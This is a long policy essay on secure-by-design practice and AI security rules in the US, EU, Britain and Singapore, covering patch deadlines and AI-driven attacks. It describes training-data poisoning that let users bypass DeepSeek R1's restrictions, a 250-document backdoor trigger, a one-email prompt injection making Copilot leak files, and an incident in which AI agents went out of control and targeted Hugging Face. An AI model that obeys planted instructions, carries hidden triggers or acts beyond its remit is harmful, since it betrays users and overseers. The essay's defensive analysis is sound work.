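Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, and customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to switch. Anderson argued that it is therefore rational for a company to release a product early and secure it later. Zoom's experience in 2020 fits this argument. Daily participants in its video meetings rose from about 10 million to more than 200 million in a few months, and serious security complaints followed. The company then stopped work on new features for 90 days to deal with them, and it kept its place in the market.

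In April 2025, Patrick Opet, the head of security at JPMorgan Chase, wrote in an open letter to the bank's suppliers that competition was driving them to put new features ahead of security.

Many early products have also lost to later ones, as early search engines did to Google. A bad security record can keep a vendor from selling to hospitals and banks. And haste benefits users, as it did when people needed video calls in the spring of 2020. The premise holds best where customers are choosing a product for the first time and will find it hard to switch, as in much of the market for AI assistants now.

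A CISA official who had worked on secure software at Morgan Stanley wrote in a CISA article on the Secure by Design movement that building in security was never easy or cheap, even with large resources, but that the payoff was undeniable.

### Late repairs cost more, but probably not 100 times more

Security companies and consultants often claim that a flaw costs 100 times more to fix after release than at the design stage. They usually attribute the figure to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The software developer Laurent Bossavit looked for the research and found a 1987 textbook that cited notes from a 1981 IBM training course. The institute was a training programme for IBM's employees, and nobody has produced the data behind the figure.

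A more respectable source for a similar claim is Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software economics, who reported in 1981 that the ratio was around 100 on large projects but only about five on small ones. Those projects date from a time when teams wrote complete specifications before any code. In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 more recent projects and found no consistent evidence that problems took longer to fix when teams dealt with them later.

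That study covered ordinary defects and the developers' own time, but not what customers spend on installing patches or recovering from attacks, which is most of what matters in security. It also offers little evidence about flaws that come from a basic design choice. For instance, to remove memory errors from a large program, a company may have to rewrite it in another programming language, which can take years. The cost of a late repair depends heavily on whether the mistake is in one line or in the structure of the product.

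If late repairs really cost makers 100 times more than early ones, as is often claimed, makers would not need a pledge to persuade them to start early. Security comes late partly because much of the extra cost falls on others.

### What is different about AI products

AI developers face all of these incentives, and competition among them adds to the pressure to release early. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to assess new models for dangerous abilities, when it had once allowed months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The testers were assessing what the models could do, not whether someone could hijack them, but short deadlines probably leave less time for both kinds of testing.

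The race weakens only some kinds of protection. An AI company has a commercial reason to guard its model's weights and keep its service running, because it bears the loss itself if the weights are stolen or the service goes down. It has much less reason to look for hidden tampering with a model's behaviour, which harms customers and may never come to light. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) similarly judge in *AI Integrity* that market forces take good care of uptime, but that protection of secrets such as weights is incomplete and tampering gets too little attention.

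In one of their examples, from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. The text later let users get around the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The case for acting early is strong here because a developer that finds bad data after training may have to retrain the model.

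Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company trains the model and another builds the product. In 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry guessed a very common password and got into the system behind a chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's. They could have reached as many as 64 million applications. McDonald's blamed Paradox.ai, the vendor. The flaw was not specific to AI, and it fell under the pledge's goal on default passwords.

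A weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, was much more closely tied to the model. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Copilot send out information from the recipient's files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. The repair was late but fairly cheap, which counts against the premise that late fixes cost more. But it closed only one route, and an assistant that reads strangers' email and has access to private files remains open to other prompt injection attacks. The joint guidelines of 2023 ask both model makers and product builders to reduce that risk, but a contract between them may not require both to do so.

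Models also change quickly. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos Preview before CISA had full access to the original. Whenever the model changes, the hospital assistant must be tested against hostile letters again. New models often resist such attacks better, which tempts a vendor to wait for the next one instead of limiting what the assistant can do.

Many organisations have also adopted AI before their security staff could examine it. In a World Economic Forum survey from January 2025, 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. A year later, 64% did. The survey covers organisations that use AI, so it doesn't show when developers consult their own security teams, but the increase suggests that late review was partly due to the early rush to adopt AI.

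Even a company that knows what to do may not do it. Gekker and colleagues list cost, integration difficulties and lack of staff among the reasons that organisations don't use available fixes. They also argue that governments should help pay for some protections against hostile states, because no single company could justify the expense commercially. Better-informed customers would therefore not be enough to secure those protections.

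AI may also make early security easier. Developers can have a model search a new program for flaws before release, while they can still change the design without disturbing customers. In July 2026, CIS and SAFECode (2026), two organisations that publish security guidance, added this use of AI to their guide for assessing software makers. They advise developers to test and review code written by AI in the same way as code written by people.

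### Government purchasing rules

A government can refuse to buy insecure software without asking a legislature for power to regulate the companies that write it, and the United States tried this. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to buy only from software makers that followed secure development practices, and in March 2024 CISA released a form on which a company's representative had to attest that it did. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered vendors to submit evidence for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June. In January 2026 OMB also withdrew the general requirement that agencies collect the forms, calling it burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask for.

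OMB's complaint had some basis, since signing a form doesn't make a program safer and paperwork burdens small vendors most. But Biden's evidence requirement was meant to address the first problem, and the government dropped it before anyone could see whether it worked.

Attestations can have legal consequences too. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies products with security weaknesses while claiming they met security standards. Illumina did not admit wrongdoing. The Justice Department did not need to show that anyone had broken into the machines.

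Government purchasing rules have a limited reach. If a Veterans Affairs hospital insisted on an assistant that can't send email by itself, the vendor might give every hospital that version because one version is cheaper to maintain, or it might build a special product for the government and leave the rest unchanged. Private buyers can make similar demands, and CISA's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) encourages purchasing managers to use its list as a benchmark for vendors. But the smallest buyers, who most need the help, have the least bargaining power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 is also a reminder that a government can use this kind of leverage over AI developers for purposes other than security.

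### Software liability

One way to make software makers pay for breaches is to hold them legally liable. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming liability by contract. The law would have included a "safe harbor" protecting companies that followed good practices from lawsuits over breaches. Congress has not passed such a law. The European Union has chosen to regulate products directly through its Cyber Resilience Act.

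The case for liability is that makers decide how much to spend on security, so they should bear the consequences. Liability would also help customers who can't judge a product's security, because they could claim compensation if it failed.

Opponents of liability worry about what a court would count as reasonable care. A rule against known, preventable mistakes such as default passwords would be fairly easy to apply. For prompt injection, a court could not reasonably demand a model that never obeys a hidden instruction, since nobody can build one. It could ask whether the vendor limited what the assistant could do, but someone would have to write that standard and keep revising it. Unpaid authors of open-source software would need an exemption. Liability might also make companies more secretive, because an honest account of a flaw could become evidence against them, whereas the agencies have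 advised companies since 2023 to publish more.

Fear of lawsuits may already have weakened the voluntary approach. Help Net Security suggests that vendors resist "owning security outcomes", CISA's phrase, because it hints at legal liability. CISA's August review addresses neither that resistance nor why the voluntary pledges have underdelivered.

### Pledges with published measurements

A pledge is the easiest of these remedies to start and needs no new law. Timothy Chick of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute told ReversingLabs, a security company, that organisations are more likely to reach a goal if they commit to it publicly, and that others join when leading companies do. The list of signatories grew from 68 to 367, which supports his claim that others join. There is far less evidence on whether public commitment helps organisations reach their goals.

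Companies are still making similar promises. In August 2026 nearly 130 organisations signed an open letter, led by OpenAI, calling for a surge in cyber defence, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. Anthropic also signed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reported that the letter followed several breaches involving AI models, including one in July in which OpenAI's own agents went out of control and targeted the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories urged leaders to prioritise defence immediately and organisations to fix existing weaknesses. Outsiders would find it harder to check progress on these requests than on CISA's seven goals.

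Published measurements would make a pledge much more useful to buyers. Okta's 91% is a good example, because it is a share of a defined group and Okta can report it again next year. An AI vendor could publish how often a fixed set of hidden instructions succeeds against its product. Anthropic already publishes such figures for some of its models. A company might train its model on these instructions, so an outside body would have to keep part of the set private and replace it regularly.

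Measuring security by counting disclosed flaws makes companies that test thoroughly look bad, as CISA and its partners warned in 2023. The industry's reaction to CISA's first version of the pledge suggests that stricter terms would drive some signers away. CISA accepted weaker terms and got a long list of signers. A hospital would learn more about what it was buying from a shorter list of companies that reported the same few numbers every year.

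## 2025 to 2026: standards and laws outside the United States

While American companies were reporting their own progress under CISA's pledge, the British government was rewriting the joint guidelines of November 2023 as numbered requirements that buyers could put in contracts. The European Union was writing security duties for software and AI into law, with fines for companies that ignore them.

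### The British code of practice

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* with the NCSC and published it on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles in five phases. Four phases match the joint guidelines, and the fifth covers the end of a system's life. For example, a vendor that retired the hospital's letter-reading assistant would have to delete its data and settings securely.

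The joint guidelines addressed a single role, the "provider". DSIT divided the work among developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who put it into use; and data custodians, who control the data it depends on. In the hospital's case, the company that trained the general model and the vendor that adapted it are both developers. The hospital is a system operator and also a data custodian, because it controls the patients' letters.

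DSIT's code also requires a developer that can't resolve a threat to tell the system operator, who must then tell the people using the system. A warning about hidden instructions would therefore have to reach the hospital's nurses. The joint guidelines had recommended something similar, but DSIT made it a requirement of the code, which uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

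Developers "shall" give a system only the permissions it needs, test it before release, publish a policy for reporting flaws and release cryptographic hashes of model components. They "should" use independent testers and share the findings with operators. A vendor could therefore test a system using only its own staff and never show the hospital the results, as long as it disclosed any threats it had not resolved.

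The code is voluntary. DSIT reported that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed the plan, and that support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents could support the code without committing to follow it, so these figures don't show how many companies would accept the same text as law.

### From British code to European standard

DSIT always intended to submit the code to ETSI, a European body that writes standards for telecommunications and digital technology. ETSI published its version, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in April 2025 as a 15-page technical specification. UKAuthority counted 13 core principles and 72 "trackable" ones in it. According to the law firm Hunton, DSIT also planned to give ETSI its implementation guide, which gives examples of how to comply.

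An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard needs a vote of national standards organisations. The revised text, EN 304 223, passed that vote, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January 2026, less than a year after the British code appeared. National bodies must then adopt a European Standard as their own. Slovenia published its edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), on 6 January.

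Britain had used this route before. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI made it a European Standard in 2020, and Parliament then gave ministers the power to impose rules drawn from it. Since April 2024, companies selling such devices in Britain have had to avoid shared default passwords, explain how to report a flaw, and state how long they will supply security updates. These three guidelines were among the easiest of the 13 to check, so if the AI code follows the same path, its rule on publishing a disclosure policy will probably become law long before its rule on withstanding attacks.

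### What a standard adds

The joint guidelines did not ask companies for evidence. An auditor can check some of the code's requirements, for example by asking for the hashes of model components and comparing them with the files.

Other requirements in the British code are much harder to test. For example, developers and operators must ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. To check this, an auditor would need to know which attacks to try and how many may succeed. The code does not specify how many attacks may succeed, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

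A European Standard also lets testing firms in different countries assess products against the same text. Germany's BSI published audit criteria in 2021, but they covered only cloud-based AI services. With a common standard, a hospital in Lyon could in principle compare an audit from Munich with one from Dublin.

The standard's biggest practical benefit is probably in contracts. The hospital's lawyers know little about data poisoning, but they can write a clause requiring the assistant to conform to EN 304 223. The hospital still has to persuade the vendor to accept the clause. If the vendor does, and its claim to conform turns out to be false, the hospital has grounds for a legal complaint, much as the US government had against Illumina.

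Meeting ETSI's EN 304 223 does not by itself show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that law. A vendor could therefore pay for an audit against EN 304 223 and later have to pay for a second audit.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly everyone who sells software or connected hardware in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

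The act makes secure by design a legal duty that starts at the planning stage. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and take the results into account in planning, design, development, production, delivery and maintenance. It must document the assessment and keep it up to date while it supports the product. A vendor that wrote the assessment only after building the product would not comply, though an inspector might struggle to prove it.

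Throughout the support period, which normally lasts at least five years, the manufacturer must also fix flaws without delay, supply free security updates, and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Several of these duties resemble goals in CISA's pledge. Most manufacturers may assess their own compliance, but some sensitive categories of product need an outside assessor.

The reporting duties began first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw attackers are already using, or of a severe incident affecting a product's security, must send an early warning "without undue delay and in any event within 24 hours", as TechInformed quotes the act. A fuller notification follows within 72 hours, and a final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that before these duties began, companies mostly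 decided for themselves what to share about vulnerabilities.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty covers products no matter when they went on sale, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, but companies only have to report flaws they know about and don't have to search old products for others. This could discourage companies from looking, although the act's other duties will require them to test products from 2027.

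In October 2023 more than 50 security specialists objected to the 24-hour deadline in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and attackers could steal. Legislators kept the deadline but let national teams delay sharing a report with other countries for security reasons. The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so at least one hostile group knows about each flaw before any government does, and the remaining danger is that others will learn of it.

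The restriction also excludes many important AI flaws from the system. Even if the duty had applied in 2025, Microsoft would probably not have had to report the email weakness in Copilot, since by its account no customers were affected.

Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts 2026 Reporting Countdown*. They can also take a product off the market, which could hurt a small vendor more than a fine.

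### How well the act fits AI products

The act covers a chat application that runs on a phone and the servers it depends on. It probably does not cover a company that only offers a model over the internet for other firms to build on, because that company sells a service. The act therefore applies more clearly to the makers of AI products, who must check the components they buy from others, than to the companies that train the models.

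The hospital assistant may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The act exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and the assistant may well be one because it helps decide which patients need care first. If the vendor sold a simpler version that only filed letters and drafted replies, the act would apply to that version.

Prompt injection makes one requirement harder to apply. From December 2027, products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. Every assistant built on a language model has a known weakness to hidden instructions, and nobody can remove it. Regulators would have to ban such assistants if they read the requirement literally, but it would mean little if they accepted a warning in the manual. The sensible middle course is to ask whether the maker has followed the NCSC's advice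 to limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product laws, are expected to follow the Commission's interpretation, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### The AI Act's cybersecurity duties

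The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has different rules for different kinds of AI. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, providers should, where appropriate, address data or model poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and exploitation of flaws in the model.

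This is much more relevant to the hospital's problems than the Cyber Resilience Act, because the vendor would have to do something about the poisoned letters. How much is unclear, since "appropriate" doesn't specify a level of protection and the standards that should define it are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

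Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, mainly against theft. Article 55 does not specify how to design a model that resists prompt injection.

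In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers meet these duties. Under the code, developers should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, such as criminals and disloyal employees. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not joined CISA's pledge, signed the code, while Meta refused. The Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine, though signing does not prove compliance.

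The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules or for refusing to give it access to a model for evaluation. CISA had no comparable power when it wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview. But the Commission's power applies only if a developer places a model on the EU market, and it is less clear whether a release to a few dozen chosen organisations would count.

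### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those in Article 55.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
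| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure (previously August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

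Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it gives the hospital's vendor a reason to keep an insecure design. If the vendor divided its assistant into parts with separate permissions in 2029, it might have to bring the whole product up to the new standard.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Another amendment allows fines for breaching that duty. The joint guidelines had not made anyone responsible for judging whether suppliers did their part.

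### ENISA, the BSI and ANSSI

The new laws have given European cyber agencies more work, but not all of the agencies have become regulators. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the online system that the agency built and runs for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. Each report goes to ENISA and to the incident response team in the manufacturer's main EU country. Germany's team is part of the BSI, and France's is part of ANSSI. The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began. Organisations that support open-source software will have to use it later.

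The Commission has also proposed a new Cybersecurity Act with more rules on certification. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* puts ENISA's estimated budget at €341 million over seven years, or about €49 million a year. That has to cover all of ENISA's work, including the platform.

National authorities handle enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office handles it for general-purpose models. ENISA cannot fine manufacturers. The BSI and ANSSI still publish advice, and in 2025 they jointly wrote design principles for systems built on language models. Their advice may have more influence now than in 2021, because a company that ignores it could have to explain its choice to a regulator.

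### Advice and testing in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. DSIT is in charge of policy and published the code. The NCSC gives technical advice and helps organisations under attack. The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests what new models can do. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, drawing on the NCSC's expertise.

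Prompt injection needs both testing and advice. Researchers can measure how often hidden instructions get past a model, but a hospital also needs to know what to do when those instructions succeed.

Neither body can compel a developer to cooperate. The institute tests models before release with developers' agreement, and it can't stop a release if the results are bad. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covered essential services, data centres and IT service companies but did not regulate the design of AI models.

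### Singapore's guidelines and the addendum on agents

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) can give binding orders to the owners of critical computer systems, including private companies, but it chose to give advice on AI instead. CSA Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) introduced two documents that apply secure by design to AI systems from planning to disposal. The guidelines contain the principles, and the companion guide contains suggested measures for carrying them out. Both are mainly for "system owners", the organisations that use AI, such as the hospital.

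In October 2025 the CSA published a draft addendum on AI agents and invited comments until the end of the year. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore was among the respondents. The final version came out on 17 June 2026, and its measures are voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

According to Computer Weekly's report on the draft, the addendum's main method is to map an agent's workflow and look for points where an attacker could interfere. If one agent at the hospital read letters and another booked appointments, the hospital would map each step from the letter's arrival to the booking. It would then see that text from a stranger's letter could reach the booking agent through the first agent's request. Mapping takes time, but a hospital could do it without access to the model, so it is more practical for a buyer than most advice about training data.

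### Who is bound, when, and what follows

| Rules | Who is bound | Stage covered | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| British code and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Design to disposal | Whatever the contract provides |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU | Planning to the end of support | Fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; removal from sale |
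| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design and the whole period of use | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; removal from sale |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation before release, then continuing | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; limits on the model's availability |
| Singapore's guidelines and addendum | Nobody | Planning to disposal | Nothing |

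The voluntary texts cover more of a product's life than the laws do, and the British code is the most detailed. The laws are less specific about what to do, but breaking them has consequences. They also apply to foreign companies, so an American company that sells software in France must follow the Cyber Resilience Act. American developers may therefore do some of what CISA asks because a European law requires it.

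Most of the consequences have yet to occur. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, and the main duties for product makers do not take effect for another year.

### Industry's objections on cost and overlap

When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost companies up to about €29 billion. It expected the act to save them between €180 billion and €290 billion a year by reducing incidents. The savings depend on how many attacks the rules prevent, which nobody could know in advance. The costs are more certain. They fall on manufacturers, while most of the savings would go to their customers, so manufacturers could reasonably object even if the Commission's figures are right.

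Industry's complaints about the AI Act had more effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson said there would be none. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the European Union adopted the delay in July 2026. The EU's main reasons were that standards were late and national authorities were unprepared, but it also conceded that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected".

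The delay was mainly due to slow work by public authorities and standards bodies. It was fair to companies, which could hardly prove their security was "appropriate" when nobody had defined the term, but those that had prepared on time gained nothing from doing so. The delay also leaves hospitals and other customers unprotected for longer.

The legislators' reply on overlap was more specific. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the amendment repeated it in the AI Act so that companies would notice it. Smaller companies may also submit simpler documents and face lower maximum fines.

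The rule doesn't help the hospital's vendor if the assistant it sells is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices. The vendor would have to comply with the rules for medical devices, the AI Act and data protection law, and could have to report one leaked batch of letters to several authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under several laws. The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with older product laws, a year before Article 15 of the AI Act applies to medical devices.

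## June 2026: binding orders for federal agencies, voluntary testing for AI developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, while European legislators were putting security duties on companies. The order gives instructions to federal agencies and offers AI developers voluntary testing. It came two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

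### What the order requires and what it offers

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance, through CISA, to speed up the defence of civilian government networks. CISA also had to expand programmes that supply AI tools for defence, and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Pentagon had the same 30 days to prioritise defending its own systems. The Treasury had to work with CISA and the NSA to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

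The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to "design a voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The developer could then give the government early access to the model and work with officials to choose which other organisations also get it early. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

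Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a licensing system that Trump created by executive order unless it rested on an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress. A statute already gives CISA power over civilian agencies, so the order only had to tell CISA to use that power.

Agencies depend partly on developers' cooperation to carry out their part of the order. CISA is to help rural hospitals get tools that include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but it can only help distribute models that their developers have agreed to share.

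### Four questions about every flaw

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order. Attackers can locate the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the software before and after the update. *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. Researchers are also using AI to find flaws, so agencies have more patches to install in less time.

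The directive replaces two older ones, including the 2021 directive that created the known exploited vulnerabilities catalog. Under the 2021 rules every flaw in the catalog had a flat deadline, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, whether the affected machine faced the internet or sat in a locked room. An agency must now ask four yes-or-no questions about each flaw:

- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
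- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog, meaning that attackers are already using it?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or all the information on the system, and not just part of it?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a public identifier. Each federal agency has to answer the question about exposure itself, so it needs an up-to-date record of every system that outsiders can reach. CISA (2026) requires agencies to confirm the addresses of those systems every quarter.

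The four answers give 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each, and the table below rearranges them.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalog, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
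| Not in catalog, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalog, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| In catalog, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. CISA requires agencies to check for intruders only when attackers are already using a flaw and it gives them total control. Someone may have broken in before the patch arrived, and installing it would not remove them.

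### Two flaws in one hospital

Suppose a Veterans Affairs hospital runs an AI assistant that reads patients' letters, and researchers find a flaw in the program that opens attachments. A malformed file sent through the patients' web page lets the sender run any command on the server. Criminals have written a script that sends such files to thousands of organisations, and CISA has added the flaw to its catalog. The answer to all four questions is yes, so the hospital has three days to install the patch and must also look for intruders.

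The other flaw is in a staff rota program that works only on the hospital's internal network. An employee who spends an hour exploiting it by hand can see when colleagues are on holiday. Nobody is known to have used it in an attack. The answer to all four questions is no, so the hospital can leave the flaw until it next upgrades the program, which might be a year away.

The deadlines can change. If attackers started using the rota flaw and CISA added it to the catalog, the hospital would have 14 days. Taking the web page offline would also have extended the deadline for the attachment flaw from three days to 60 if that flaw had not yet been in the catalog. Once the flaw is in the catalog, the hospital has three days and has to check for intruders even if it disconnects the server.

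ComplianceHub.Wiki describes two flaws that CISA dealt with in August 2026. One, from 2019, let outsiders run code on Microsoft's SQL Server, a widely used database, and agencies got three days to fix it. The other, from 2015, was in a Linux component and could be used only by attackers who had already broken into the machine, so agencies got two weeks.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's three-day timetable for checking for intruders. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalog, an agency should work out whether it needs a check and set up a way to communicate that doesn't rely on systems the attacker may control. Within 24 hours it should save whatever is in the machine's memory, which disappears when the power goes off, and only then install the patch. It should spend the second day looking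 for signs of access or stolen data, and finish a report by the end of the third. A small agency without a night shift could miss the first deadline before anyone came to work.

The directive does not cover hidden instructions in a patient's letter, because its deadlines apply only to flaws in the public list of vulnerabilities.

### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Before issuing the directive, CISA analysed the flaws at one large agency. Only 1% fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If that is typical, agencies should have less work overall and more time for urgent flaws. But one agency is weak evidence about a hundred others, and CISA had discussed the new deadlines with only "a few" agencies.

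Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch that fast. Organisations usually take far longer, with a median of 43 days in Verizon's figures, and they fully fixed a smaller share of catalog flaws in 2025 than the 38% of a year earlier. Those figures cover organisations of every kind, so they may not describe federal agencies well.

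Agencies had 60 days to revise their procedures and 180 days to start meeting the deadlines, so the final date is Monday, 7 December 2026. CISA does not appear to have published a count of the agencies that were ready in the days before it. Most agencies missed the deadline in the closest precedent, Directive 25-01, and CISA has no more power to punish them now than it had then. SecurityWeek noted that the 2021 catalog directive had no penalty either.

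Directive 26-04 is easier to obey in one way, because it lets agencies drop some work as well as adding some. But patching faster is risky, because an untested patch can break a system. Some of the outages of November 2026 followed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. That is a reason for agencies to test patches first, but a three-day deadline leaves little time to do so.

The directive also affects some companies. Inside Privacy explains that the directive does not bind a contractor unless the contract requires it, but that it directs agencies to review their contracts for needed changes. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that matching rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory by 7 December. A company that wants to sell agencies an AI service from its own cloud will therefore have to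 keep the software around the model patched.

### Attackers who automate

On 30 November 2026, a week before the deadline, CISA warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model carries out stages of an attack, such as scanning for weak points and trying ways in. MeriTalk reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It named ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike among the tools. CISA did not say how many incidents there were or identify the agencies, so it is hard to tell how common these attacks are.

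The tools let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each, but CISA stressed that they exploit the same flaws with the same techniques as before. Its advice was therefore familiar: keep fewer systems on the internet, patch the riskiest flaws first as Directive 26-04 prescribes, use strong login protection, and practise responding to incidents.

The tools described in the alert are meant to automate attacks, and one of the four questions that determine the directive's deadlines is whether attackers can automate an attack. Changing that answer from "no" to "yes" shortens the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. For example, the deadline for an exposed system with a flaw that gives total control drops from 14 days to three. If the tools keep improving and CISA updates its answers to match, the three-day group will probably grow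 well beyond the 1% that CISA measured, as Beardsley predicted.

Even three days may be too long. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection, and argued that defenders also need automation, which Elastic sells. His figure describes what happens after a break-in, which a patch installed in time would prevent. But it supports CISA's advice to decide in advance who may disconnect a system, since eight minutes leaves too little time to decide during an attack.

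### Which models the government wants to see

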